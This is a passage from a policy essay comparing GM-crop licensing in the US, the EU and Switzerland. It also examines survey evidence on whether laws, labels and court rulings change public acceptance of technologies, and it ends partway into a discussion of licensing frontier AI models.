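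Companies wanted these rules. A former Monsanto executive told the New York Times in 2001 that he and colleagues had visited Vice President George Bush in 1986, before the company had any GM crop to sell, and pressed him for regulation. In line with the legitimation argument, they hoped that federal oversight would reassure the public.

Because the United States used existing statutes, review oddly depended on how a GM plant was made. The Department of Agriculture had authority over plant pests, so it reviewed a GM plant if the developer had used DNA from a pest or had used a pest to carry the new gene into the plant. Most early developers did, because a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants is a convenient carrier. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the developer, Scotts, had shot the genes into the plant's cells and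 used no pest DNA. By changing the technique, Scotts had avoided the need for a licence while producing much the same grass.

A developer whose plant comes under review by the US Department of Agriculture gets clearance for field trials and then petitions the department to stop regulating it. If the department agrees, anyone can plant the crop anywhere. A plant that makes its own insecticide also needs an EPA registration, which carries continuing conditions, such as planting some ordinary maize nearby to slow the evolution of resistant insects. The FDA's review of GM food is formally voluntary, but companies routinely go through it.

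Conditions on approval could fail here too. The EPA approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, only for animal feed because it might cause allergies in people. Farmers and grain elevators mixed it with other maize, and in 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone.

The crops spread quickly after farmers began planting them widely in 1996. According to the Department of Agriculture's yearly survey, the share of land planted with GM varieties rose between 2000 and 2024 from 25 to 94 percent for maize, from 54 to 96 percent for soybeans and from 61 to 96 percent for cotton. Farmers had good reason to buy GM seed whatever the law, since they could now clear weeds from a growing field with one herbicide.

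The American conditions limited the range of GM products much more than the area planted. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford estimated in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007) that approval of a new GM maize cost a company roughly $6 million to $15 million. A company can recover that cost from maize but would struggle to recover it from lettuce. The fixed cost favoured large applicants, as it did with the permits that Biber and Ruhl describe.

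In 2020 the Department of Agriculture replaced the plant-pest trigger with rules based on a plant's new trait, and exempted changes that conventional breeding could also produce. A federal judge in California struck down the 2020 rules in December 2024, and the department went back to the older ones.

### How the European Union authorizes a GM product

Directive 2001/18, on releasing GM organisms into the environment, and Regulation 1829/2003, on GM food and feed, prohibit the sale of any GM product in the EU without authorization. Everything made by the listed techniques needs authorization, whether or not it contains DNA from a pest. The main procedure has five steps.

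1. The company applies through a national authority, with safety studies, a method for detecting the product and a plan for monitoring it.
2. The European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion. It aims to take six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks the company for more data.
3. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of the countries with at least 65 percent of the population.
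4. If there is no such majority either way, the draft goes to an appeal committee, which votes under the same rule.
5. If that committee also deadlocks, the Commission may decide alone.

An authorization lasts ten years, after which the company has to apply for renewal. In 2015 the Commission acknowledged that member states had never produced a qualified majority for an authorization under the 2003 regulation. As a result, the last step of the procedure, designed as a fallback, had become the normal way of deciding.

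### The de facto moratorium and the trade ruling

The de facto moratorium began in October 1998 under earlier European rules, from 1990, that also required authorization. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would prevent new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The Commission could have continued approving products but did not. It ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving imports of Bt11, a GM sweet maize, after the member states had deadlocked. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel dated the end to August 2003 only because the WTO set up the panel that month.

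Field trials fell during the halt by almost 80 percent according to one published figure and 87 percent according to another. The figures probably differ because they cover different years. Trial numbers kept dropping after their peak in the late 1990s, so a later end year gives a larger fall.

The moratorium did not cover field trials, which national authorities approve and could have kept approving. But a company has little reason to test a crop it does not expect to sell, and in a 2003 survey for the Commission's research centre, companies and institutes that had cancelled GM projects blamed uncertain rules and low public acceptance. Approved field releases in the United States peaked at 1,194 in 2002. European trials never recovered. Three organizations notified Spain's authorities of new open-field trials in 2025, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*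 (Guerrero, 2025), a report by U.S. Department of Agriculture staff in Madrid.

The WTO panel's 2006 ruling went against the EU on narrow grounds. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, both generally and for 24 of 27 individual products, and that six member states had banned EU-approved products without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM products were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU could therefore keep its licensing system as long as it processed applications without undue delay. It settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and its treatment of imports and of cultivation continued to diverge.

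### Many imports and one crop

By early 2015 the European Commission had authorized 58 GM products for food and feed. It continues to renew authorizations, and in March 2026 *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/518* (2026) renewed the one for T25 maize. Guerrero reports that Spain imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it genetically modified. Practically all the animal feed on sale there contains some.

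Licensing changed where imports came from. The EU approved new American varieties years after American farmers had started planting them, and a cargo containing an unapproved variety could not enter. Exports of American maize to Spain fell sharply after 1998, and traders turned to Brazil, Ukraine and other EU countries. American maize has returned in some recent years, when it was cheap or other harvests were poor.

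European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop, MON810, a Monsanto maize with a bacterial gene that kills the corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalks. The EU approved it in 1998, before the halt. The chemical company BASF got approval in 2010 for a potato with starch suited to paper-making, but stopped selling it in Europe within two years. The table shows the area planted with MON810. The figures up to 2018 come from *Twenty-one years of using insect resistant GM maize in Spain and Portugal* (2020), and the 2024 figure comes from the French watch group Inf’OGM (2024).

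| Year | Spain (hectares) | Portugal (hectares) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 136,962 | 8,202 | 145,164 |
| 2015 | 107,749 | 8,047 | 115,796 |
| 2018 | 115,246 | 5,886 | 121,132 |
| 2024 | 69,149 | 962 | 70,111 |

Other EU countries grew another 3,500 hectares or so in 2013, the peak year, and none in 2024. The world total reached 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, so about one hectare in every 3,000 is in the EU. Guerrero expected almost 70,000 hectares in Spain in 2025, which suggests the decline there has stopped.

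The Spanish Ministry of Agriculture's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* (2024) estimates the area planted with genetically modified varieties by dividing the number of seed packs by 1.9, the number a farmer is assumed to use per hectare. It puts 25,898 hectares, more than a third of the national total, in the province of Huesca, where the corn borer is a constant pest.

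Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has let EU member states opt out of growing genetically modified crops. A country can ask a company to exclude the country's territory from an authorization. If the company refuses, the country can ban the crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without showing that the crop is dangerous. That change removed the WTO panel's grounds for faulting national bans. Nineteen countries banned MON810 in all or part of their territory, according to a U.S. Department of Agriculture report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project (*USDA*, 2021).

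The opt-outs removed few crops from European fields. France had already banned MON810 maize in 2008, a year after its farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of it, and Germany banned it in 2009. Nine countries declined to opt out, but only two of them, Spain and Portugal, still grow the maize. Farmers in the other seven, including Romania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, can legally plant it but don't.

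### Why similar laws led to different results

Comparing how the EU treats imports and cultivation of GM crops is more informative than comparing the EU with the United States, because the same committees and the same Commission handle both imports and cultivation. Livestock farmers would have had trouble feeding their animals without GM soybeans, so refusing imports would have been expensive. Refusing a new maize seed caused most European farmers little visible loss. The Commission therefore used its power to break deadlocks over imports but left cultivation applications undecided.

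Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow a maize called 1507 in Europe, and the food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers voted in February 2014, nineteen countries opposed the crop and five supported it, which fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. Under the rules then in force the Commission was supposed to approve the crop, but it never did. No single country can veto cultivation, but a large group of countries comes close to having a veto when the Commission is unwilling to overrule them.

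American agencies decide on genetically modified crops without a vote by politicians, so opponents have to go to court, where they have won delays. Judges stopped new planting of a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa from 2007 until 2011, when the Department of Agriculture cleared it again after a fuller environmental study.

In both Europe and the United States, a company must produce evidence before it sells a reviewed crop. The company bears this burden of proof for longer in Europe, where approvals expire, than in the United States, where the Department of Agriculture's clearance has no end date. The FDA also starts by presuming that food from a GM plant is as safe as the food it resembles. Europe's rules grew partly out of the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a suspected harm before scientists have established it.

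Labels gave European food companies another reason to avoid GM ingredients. Food must carry a label if any ingredient is more than 0.9 percent GM, but meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed do not need one. Guerrero found that Spanish food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label. Maize for human consumption also fetches a better price. As a result, GM maize and soybeans go into animal feed. In the United States, companies did not have to disclose GM ingredients nationally until 2022, when GM varieties already covered more than nine-tenths of the country's maize and soybean land.

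British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it did well for over two years. During a public scare in 1998 and 1999, before the European law was complete, the supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own brands and the purée disappeared. The label had not put shoppers off at first, though its effect on attitudes is hard to isolate without experiments.

Buyers could also stop a crop that American regulators had approved if they thought their customers would object. Monsanto sold an insect-resistant potato from the mid-1990s and withdrew it in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers turned it down. In 2004 the company shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because growers feared losing export customers. The modified crops that approval allowed to spread across American farmland mostly become feed, fuel, fibre, oil and sweeteners, and shoppers rarely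 see them as recognizable food.

### Whether Europe has a ban in effect

Seed companies have long regarded the European system as a ban in practice. In 2013 Monsanto announced that it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in Europe, calling the EU "effectively a conventional seed market", according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013), a newsletter that favours the technology. When companies do not apply, there are no refusals to count, whereas American prosecutors keep filing wiretap applications and judges turn down almost none of them.

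Farmers in the EU grow a GM crop, and planted it on between 28 and 37 percent of Spain's maize land from 2013 to 2018. The EU has also let in millions of tonnes of GM feed, which a ban would have kept out. Much of the later fall in Spain's GM maize planting had causes unrelated to the approval system, such as drought, expensive inputs and more profitable crops.

This reply is right about imports but weaker on cultivation. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and says that seed companies are losing interest in supplying it. It became obsolete because the EU approved no successor for cultivation, while maize growers elsewhere can buy varieties with several newer traits. Monsanto applied to renew MON810's approval in 2007, and the application is still pending after member states deadlocked on it in 2017. The licensing system has effectively banned GM crops for nearly every European farmer who might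 want to grow them. The main exception is the Ebro valley in north-eastern Spain.

The de facto ban has also proved more durable than most formal bans on police face recognition. Nobody had to defend it in a repeal vote, and hidden planting would be fairly easy to detect, since a laboratory can test a leaf or a shipment for the inserted gene.

### The law on gene-edited plants

That kind of test does not work on many plants altered by newer methods. Tools such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals for more than 75 years to cause thousands of random mutations, and the resulting varieties are legal without a GM authorization. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), the plant breeder Bruno Studer points out that nobody can tell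 from the finished plant whether such a change came from an editing tool, radiation or nature.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the newer techniques fell under the GM rules. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025, and Parliament approved it on June 17, 2026. The law divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

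| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Verification that the plant qualifies | Safety assessment and authorization under GM rules |
| Labels | On seed, with a public database of varieties | Full GM labelling and tracing |
| National opt-out from growing | No | Yes |
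| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Category 1 status removes most of the obstacles that stopped GM crops in Europe. A company doesn't need a safety authorization for each product or a label on the food. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the EU has moved part of the technology from a specific permit to something close to a general one.

But a plant cannot enter Category 1 if its new trait is tolerance of a herbicide or production of a known insecticide. Those two traits account for nearly all the GM maize, soybeans and cotton in American fields. The EU has opened the easier route to gene-edited plants but excluded from it the kinds of crop that spread fastest under the American system. Supporters expect the route to bring drought-tolerant and disease-resistant crops and low-gluten wheat.

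Opponents say the law abandons people who want to avoid these plants. A statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Opponents also worry that patents could let a few companies control traits that small breeders need. The law requires applicants to declare relevant patents but only invites them to promise fair licences. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, instead see the law as too restrictive, pointing to the ban in organic farming and the lack of any similar route for edited farm animals and microbes.

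The law entered into force in July 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028, and until then gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to write the detailed verification requirements. Once the law applies, if companies bring out many Category 1 crops and farmers plant them, the old authorization procedure was probably the main obstacle. If supermarkets refuse these crops as they refused GM ingredients in the 1990s, changing the law will have mattered much less.

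### Switzerland's renewed moratorium

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, explicitly bans commercial cultivation of GM crops. Voters approved a five-year moratorium in November 2005, and Parliament has extended it several times, most recently in June 2025. It now runs to the end of 2030, twenty-five years after the vote, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's expert committee on biosafety (SECB). Like the EU's rules, the moratorium does not cover imports, and Swiss authorities have approved one GM soybean and three kinds of GM maize for food or feed. Field trials are also legal.

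The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) originally defended extending the moratorium on GM crops as a way to gain time for research. A national programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from the crops, but Parliament still extended the moratorium that year. Swiss farmers also market their food as GM-free, and no safety study would have changed that. By 2025 the extension was barely controversial. Swissinfo reported that the Senate passed it with no votes against and two abstentions, and that both chambers accepted the government's request for five years, although the original bill had asked for two.

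One reason for the longer extension was that the Swiss government had not finished a law on gene editing. Parliament wanted a draft by mid-2024, but the Federal Council postponed it to early 2026. The Council planned an approval system for edited plants that contain no genes from other species and bring some added benefit to farming, the environment or consumers. The EU's Category 1 does not require each plant to show such a benefit. The industry association scienceindustries, in *Nach Verabschiedung der EU-Regeln für neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), complains that the conditions in the draft would make the techniques much harder to use in practice. Studer wants Switzerland to follow the EU, because different rules would complicate the cross-border exchange of seed and breeding material.

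## Surveys and experiments on regulation and public acceptance

Sales of labelled tomato purée in Britain could not show how labels affect people's attitudes. A better test compares a place that changes its rules, as Vermont did with food labels in 2016, with similar places that keep theirs.

### Vermont's labels on genetically engineered food

In 2014, Vermont's legislature passed a law requiring genetically engineered food to carry a label such as "produced using genetic engineering" from July 1, 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced Vermont's, though some packages kept their labels for months. Many scientific organizations had opposed compulsory labels, mainly because they worried that shoppers would read them as a warning.

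In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) studied how Vermont's labeling law affected opposition to such food. They combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, with three rounds before the labels appeared and two after. They measured how much higher opposition was in Vermont than nationally before and after the labels, and treated the change in that gap as the effect of the law. This comparison cancels out anything that moved opinion equally everywhere, such as a national news story.

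Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, while concern elsewhere rose slightly from 3.23 to 3.27. The gap shrank by 0.28 points. Adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics hardly changed this estimate, but letting each place have its own trend over time raised it to 0.59. Kolodinsky and Lusk calculate a 19 percent fall in opposition from the larger estimate.

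That percentage is too high because it is the fall divided by the level of opposition after the labels appeared. Dividing by the level that opposition would otherwise have reached gives 16 percent, and the simple estimate of 0.28 gives only 7 percent. Kolodinsky and Lusk added the separate trends in case opposition in Vermont had already been falling faster than elsewhere. But it had been rising, so the adjusted estimate depends on the assumption that it would have kept rising without labels.

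The averages from each round make the timing look even more important.

| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the US (concern) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels required from July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost exactly the same as three years earlier. Most of the measured effect comes from a jump in opposition shortly before the labels arrived and a steep drop four months later. Opposition may have risen again because the labels were disappearing, or because people had stopped noticing them. The November survey may also have been a fluke.

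The two surveys also asked different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. The online national survey asked how worried people were that GM food would harm their health in the next two weeks. The method removes a constant difference between the two questions, but not the effect of an event that changes answers to only one of them. Even so, the labels don't seem to have frightened people, since opposition in Vermont fell relative to the rest of the country in all five versions of the model.

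Genetically engineered food was already legal in Vermont, so Kolodinsky and Lusk's study can't show what happens when a law first permits something. It tests whether adding a safeguard, in this case labels, makes people more accepting of a lawful technology. The labels probably did, slightly and for a while. Kolodinsky and Lusk leave the reason open. Labels may give people a sense of control. According to Wallheimer, who wrote about the study for Purdue University, Lusk also suspected that people saw the labels on brands they trusted and decided the ingredients must be all right.

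People's purchases may not match their stated opinions. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found no effect of labels on the food that students chose, although many disliked GM food.

### Which uses of face recognition Americans accept

Matthew Kugler's surveys on face recognition are the most detailed guide to what the American public would want a permission law to allow. *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked 958 adults how comfortable they were with fifteen government uses of the technology. The sample matched the census on age, sex, region, education, race and ethnicity. The table gives the share who were somewhat or very comfortable with each of a selection of these uses.

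| Government use | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching all of a city's cameras for a missing child | Over 80% |
| Identifying a murder suspect from a security camera image | 78% |
| Scanning an airport for known threats | 78% |
| Identifying a car thief from a security camera image | 72% |
| Checking who enters a high school | 72% |
| Searching all of a city's cameras for a car thief | 69% |
| Identifying a witness to a murder | 63% |
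| Scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 54% |
| Fining jaywalkers | 41% |
| Identifying people at a political rally, an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting or a free show in a park | Under 40% |

Respondents' views depended heavily on the seriousness of the crime and very little on the technique. Responses to identifying a car thief from a stored image and to scanning every public camera in the city to locate the thief differed by only three percentage points. Kugler checked this in August 2023 with 642 people and added a third technique, searching a week's stored footage to map where a suspect had been. On a four-point scale, average comfort was 2.94 for identifying a suspect, 2.84 for finding a suspect's current location and 2.83 for mapping the week's movements. Maryland's model policy and the EU's AI Act treat live identification as far more dangerous than searching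 a stored image, but most of Kugler's respondents did not.

The results also complicate the argument that permitted purposes drift towards minor cases. Most of the searches that Massachusetts police requested in 2023–24 concerned theft, fraud and similar offences. These are much less serious than murder, but nearly three quarters of Kugler's respondents accepted face recognition for a car theft. If the public would have allowed those searches from the start, their growth is weak evidence that the law loosened anyone's standards.

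Respondents were more comfortable with face recognition than enthusiastic about it. Only about a third chose it over a receptionist at a public hospital, and about a quarter said they would queue for 25 minutes at an airport to avoid it.

Kugler proposes tiered rules for face recognition that borrow from the federal Wiretap Act. Police would need a warrant to identify someone from an image, and could do so only when investigating a serious crime. To track a person through live cameras, they would also have to show that other methods had failed or were impractical, and get a senior official's approval. Emergencies such as a missing child would be exempt, but police would have to document each use for later audits. Outside policing, agencies could use face recognition where they already check identity, such as at passport control, and for narrow security purposes in government buildings and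 at big events. They could not use it for general monitoring of streets and parks.

He acknowledges that his own data would not justify the stricter rule for live tracking. He adds it on democratic grounds, because he worries about a government that can find anyone through a city's cameras, even if most people accept that power. In his view, public comfort sets a minimum level of protection, which the law may exceed.

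None of the fifteen descriptions specified whether the police needed a judge's approval. The surveys therefore help a legislature choose which uses to permit, but they don't show whether requiring a warrant would have made anyone more comfortable.

### People who say a law would reassure them

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The Alan Turing Institute (2023), its partner in the survey, found 62 percent in the previous round. The view was common on both the left and the right. According to the trade publication DIGIT, 88 percent also thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm, and 65 percent said a procedure for appealing AI decisions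 would make them more comfortable.

These answers show that people want laws, not that a law has changed their attitudes. People are often bad at predicting how they will react when their privacy is at stake. Kugler cites an experiment in which almost everyone unlocked their phone and handed it to a researcher who asked for it, but only a quarter of those asked to predict their behaviour said they would.

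Demand for laws also grew as people became more worried. NatCen, a social research organization that worked on the survey, found that concern had risen for five of the six AI uses covered in both rounds. Concern about AI that assesses welfare eligibility rose from 44 to 59 percent. Rising demand for regulation may therefore mostly reflect rising alarm, and a law that met the demand might only restore the earlier level of comfort.

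The same survey found that 39 percent of the public were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 57 percent of Black and 52 percent of Asian respondents. Kugler found almost no difference by race in the United States, though he asked about comfort with specific uses. In London, where police have scanned millions of faces, Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that recent polling found most residents had concerns, including about errors and racial bias. Exposure to the cameras has evidently not ended Londoners' worry, but without an earlier poll it is unclear whether the worry has shrunk.

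Police1's *Survey* (2026) found that 54 percent of American respondents opposed police use of automatic licence plate readers, roadside cameras that record passing cars, but nearly 60 percent wanted to keep existing programmes. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in eight opposed the cameras and still wanted to keep the existing ones. This fits the theory of normalization, since people seem readier to accept a system once it is running. Many respondents also predicted that more safeguards would increase their support.

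*What the Flock?* (2026), a poll by the progressive project Navigator Research, likewise found a majority opposed to police use of cameras made by Flock, a leading supplier. The poll followed news stories about officers misusing the cameras, and 61 percent of Americans had heard about the cameras. Publicity about a technology can evidently coincide with opposition to it, at least when the news is bad.

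### Whether a ruling changes minds

Court rulings offer a better test than predictions because researchers can survey people before and after the law changes. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck did this around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision that same-sex couples have a right to marry.

Before the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment in which one group read a fake expert opinion that a favourable ruling was very likely, and another read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling were more accepting of same-sex marriage and thought other Americans were more accepting too, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Tankard and Paluck also followed 1,063 people from March to late July 2015. After the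 ruling, people thought that many more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change.

The US Supreme Court's unpopular 2022 ruling ending the constitutional right to abortion had a different effect. A draft leaked almost two months early, and Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed people before the leak, after it and after the ruling. Personal opinions on whether abortion should be legal hardly changed. But between the leak and the ruling, respondents' estimates of the share of Americans who favour legal abortion rose by about two percentage points, the opposite direction from the ruling. *Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes*, which questioned people in June and again in the autumn, found that about seven in ten had not changed their views,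 and that more of the rest had moved towards legal abortion than away from it.

Paluck's team suspects that people learn what others think from the public reaction to a ruling rather than from the court. People saw celebrations after the 2015 ruling and protests after the 2022 one (*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, Behavioral Scientist). By that explanation, a permission law would make a technology look widely accepted only if the public welcomed the law or barely noticed its opponents. A surveillance law that passed amid demonstrations might make opposition look more common than before.

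Clark and colleagues point out that people's beliefs about what others think affect whether they voice their own views. A resident who dislikes police cameras but thinks the neighbours approve may not go to the council meeting. Legitimation could work this way without changing private opinions, and a poll that asked only for personal views would not detect it.

Evidence from the American states suggests that laws sometimes change personal attitudes. According to the McGill Reporter article *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, a study in PNAS found that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalized same-sex marriage themselves. But in the fifteen states that had not done so before the 2015 Supreme Court ruling, bias had been falling and then rose, according to Inverse. The states chose when to legalize, so their residents' attitudes may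 already have been changing faster for other reasons. The reversal in the other states is harder to explain that way, which suggests that people may resist a rule imposed from outside.

Marriage and abortion are also moral questions on which most people made up their minds long ago. Few people have such long-settled views on drones or face recognition, so a law might influence opinion on them more.

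Kugler and Strahilevitz did study surveillance, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*. They tested whether people expect only as much privacy as judges protect, which would make the Katz standard circular. In June 2014 the Supreme Court held in Riley v. California that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans two weeks before the ruling, a week after it, and one and two years later, with 700 to 1,400 different people each time.

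Before the ruling, respondents thought that police needed a warrant in 66 percent of the phone searches described to them. The figure rose to 72 percent a week after the ruling and was back to 66 percent a year later. The rise occurred only among the 40 percent who said they had heard of the ruling, and it did not extend to car tracking or physical searches. The study is good evidence against the idea that a legal signal changes attitudes quickly and that the change spreads to neighbouring technologies.

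The Riley result is weaker evidence about permission, because Riley gave people more privacy, whereas critics of permission laws worry about official approval of an intrusion. Their worry also depends on repeated exposure, which a single ruling does not provide. Kugler and Strahilevitz did find a hint that exposure matters. Asked whether face recognition at a public sporting event violated people's reasonable expectations of privacy, respondents averaged 2.67 on a five-point scale in June 2014 and 2.47 in the summer of 2016. Objections to police switching on a laptop's webcam also weakened. No ruling explains either fall. Growing familiarity with the technology is a possible cause but not an established one, since expectations about cameras in parks and phone location records did not change significantly.

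### Justified trust and unearned reassurance

Suppose a legislature requires police to get a warrant for face recognition searches, and public support rises. The rise reflects justified trust if the requirement stops improper searches, and unearned reassurance if police go on searching as before. Supporters of permission laws hope for justified trust, while critics such as Zalnieriute expect unearned reassurance.

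New Orleans's 2022 ordinance may have falsely reassured residents, because police received live alerts for two years despite it. But nobody seems to have surveyed residents about the ordinance before and after the alerts became public, so the number of people it reassured is unknown.

An ordinary opinion poll can't separate the two, because it measures acceptance, not protection. An experiment could, by telling randomly chosen groups different things about the same technology. The percentages below are invented and show the share of each group that supports police face recognition.

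| What the group reads | If support follows protection | If the word "warrant" is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Police have no special rules | 50% | 50% |
| Police need a warrant | 60% | 60% |
| Police need a warrant, and searches have fallen by two thirds | 65% | 61% |
| Police need a warrant, but searches have not fallen | 51% | 60% |

A study with only the top two groups would find the same ten-point rise in both columns. The bottom two groups distinguish the columns, because people in those groups learn whether the rule works.

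Kugler ran an experiment with a similar structure in January 2023, but he varied the description of the software's accuracy, not the law. He randomly gave 608 people one of three short descriptions. One said face recognition was highly accurate with good photographs, another emphasized that it can miss the right person, and the third emphasized that it can pick the wrong one. People who read about mistakes were less comfortable with all five uses he tested, from school entrances to a citywide search for a missing child, but most were still comfortable with most of the uses.

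Acceptance therefore follows how well a tool works, but only loosely. People did respond to bad news, which is mildly encouraging for the view that trust can be justified. But if people judge rules the way they judge software, a safeguard could perform poorly without losing much public support. Kugler's respondents had the evidence in front of them as they answered, unlike most people who hear that a law protects them.

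The Vermont study can't distinguish the two kinds of trust because Kolodinsky and Lusk didn't ask people why their views had changed. The labels didn't alter the food, so anyone who concluded that it had become safer was wrong. But the labels gave shoppers who object to genetic engineering a way to avoid it, and anyone who became less hostile for that reason was responding to a real benefit.

The Riley surveys come closer, because they concern a real protection whose legal content is known. A year after the ruling, people expected no more privacy than before it, although police still needed a warrant. People had stopped noticing a safeguard they had, rather than being too easily reassured by it. A rule can reassure people more than it should only if they know it exists and overestimate it, and by then only 21 percent said they had heard of the decision. Safeguards that people see regularly,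 such as consent screens or package labels, are more likely to reassure them than a warrant rule they rarely see in use.

Britain could soon provide a test using a real law, because the government has promised a statute on police face recognition, which the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' survey already covers. If concern falls after the statute passes, researchers could compare the fall with opinions on AI in welfare decisions, which the statute is unlikely to cover, and with police records of faces scanned and people wrongly stopped. A drop in wrongful stops would suggest that the public's greater trust was justified, but if police practice did not change, the law would have reassured people without protecting them.

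## Licensing-style rules for frontier AI

A licence for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would be a safeguard that few people ever saw in use, much like the warrant rule for phones. Strict licensing would bar a company from training or releasing such a model until an authority approved. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a system, though both have rules that come close. In June 2026 the American government forced one company to withdraw two models and pressed another into holding back a third, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

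### The parts of a licence

A licensing law must define who has to apply, and most proposals start from computing power, measured by the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law applies from 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses a serious risk from 10²⁵, a tenth as many. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against the chips and electricity used. But the same computing power yields better models every year, and a developer can make a small model much stronger by training it on a larger one's answers. So a threshold that covers the most dangerous models when legislators choose it will miss some of them a few years later.

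A trigger based on a model's measured abilities tracks the danger more closely, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether the law covers it, and by then the developer has built it and may already be using it. The law could also cover any company above a certain size, whatever model it is working on.

The fullest recent design is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He bases it on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a computing threshold to a qualified tester, which could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The tester would check for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three.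 If the results showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block or reverse the release, but only on those four grounds.

Revoking an approval works only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers, where it can shut the service down overnight. Nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it, so a regulator's only chance to stop a downloadable model is before release. Revoking an approval can also be harder than refusing one, because American law treats some licences as property, which the government may not take away without notice and a hearing.

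Proposals like Amodei's go back to 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in September. Congress did not act on either idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

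### How Washington stopped releases without a licensing law

Seventeen months later, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a new review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares it with the duty he had revoked. The main difference is that the new review is voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury, federal agencies design secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days.

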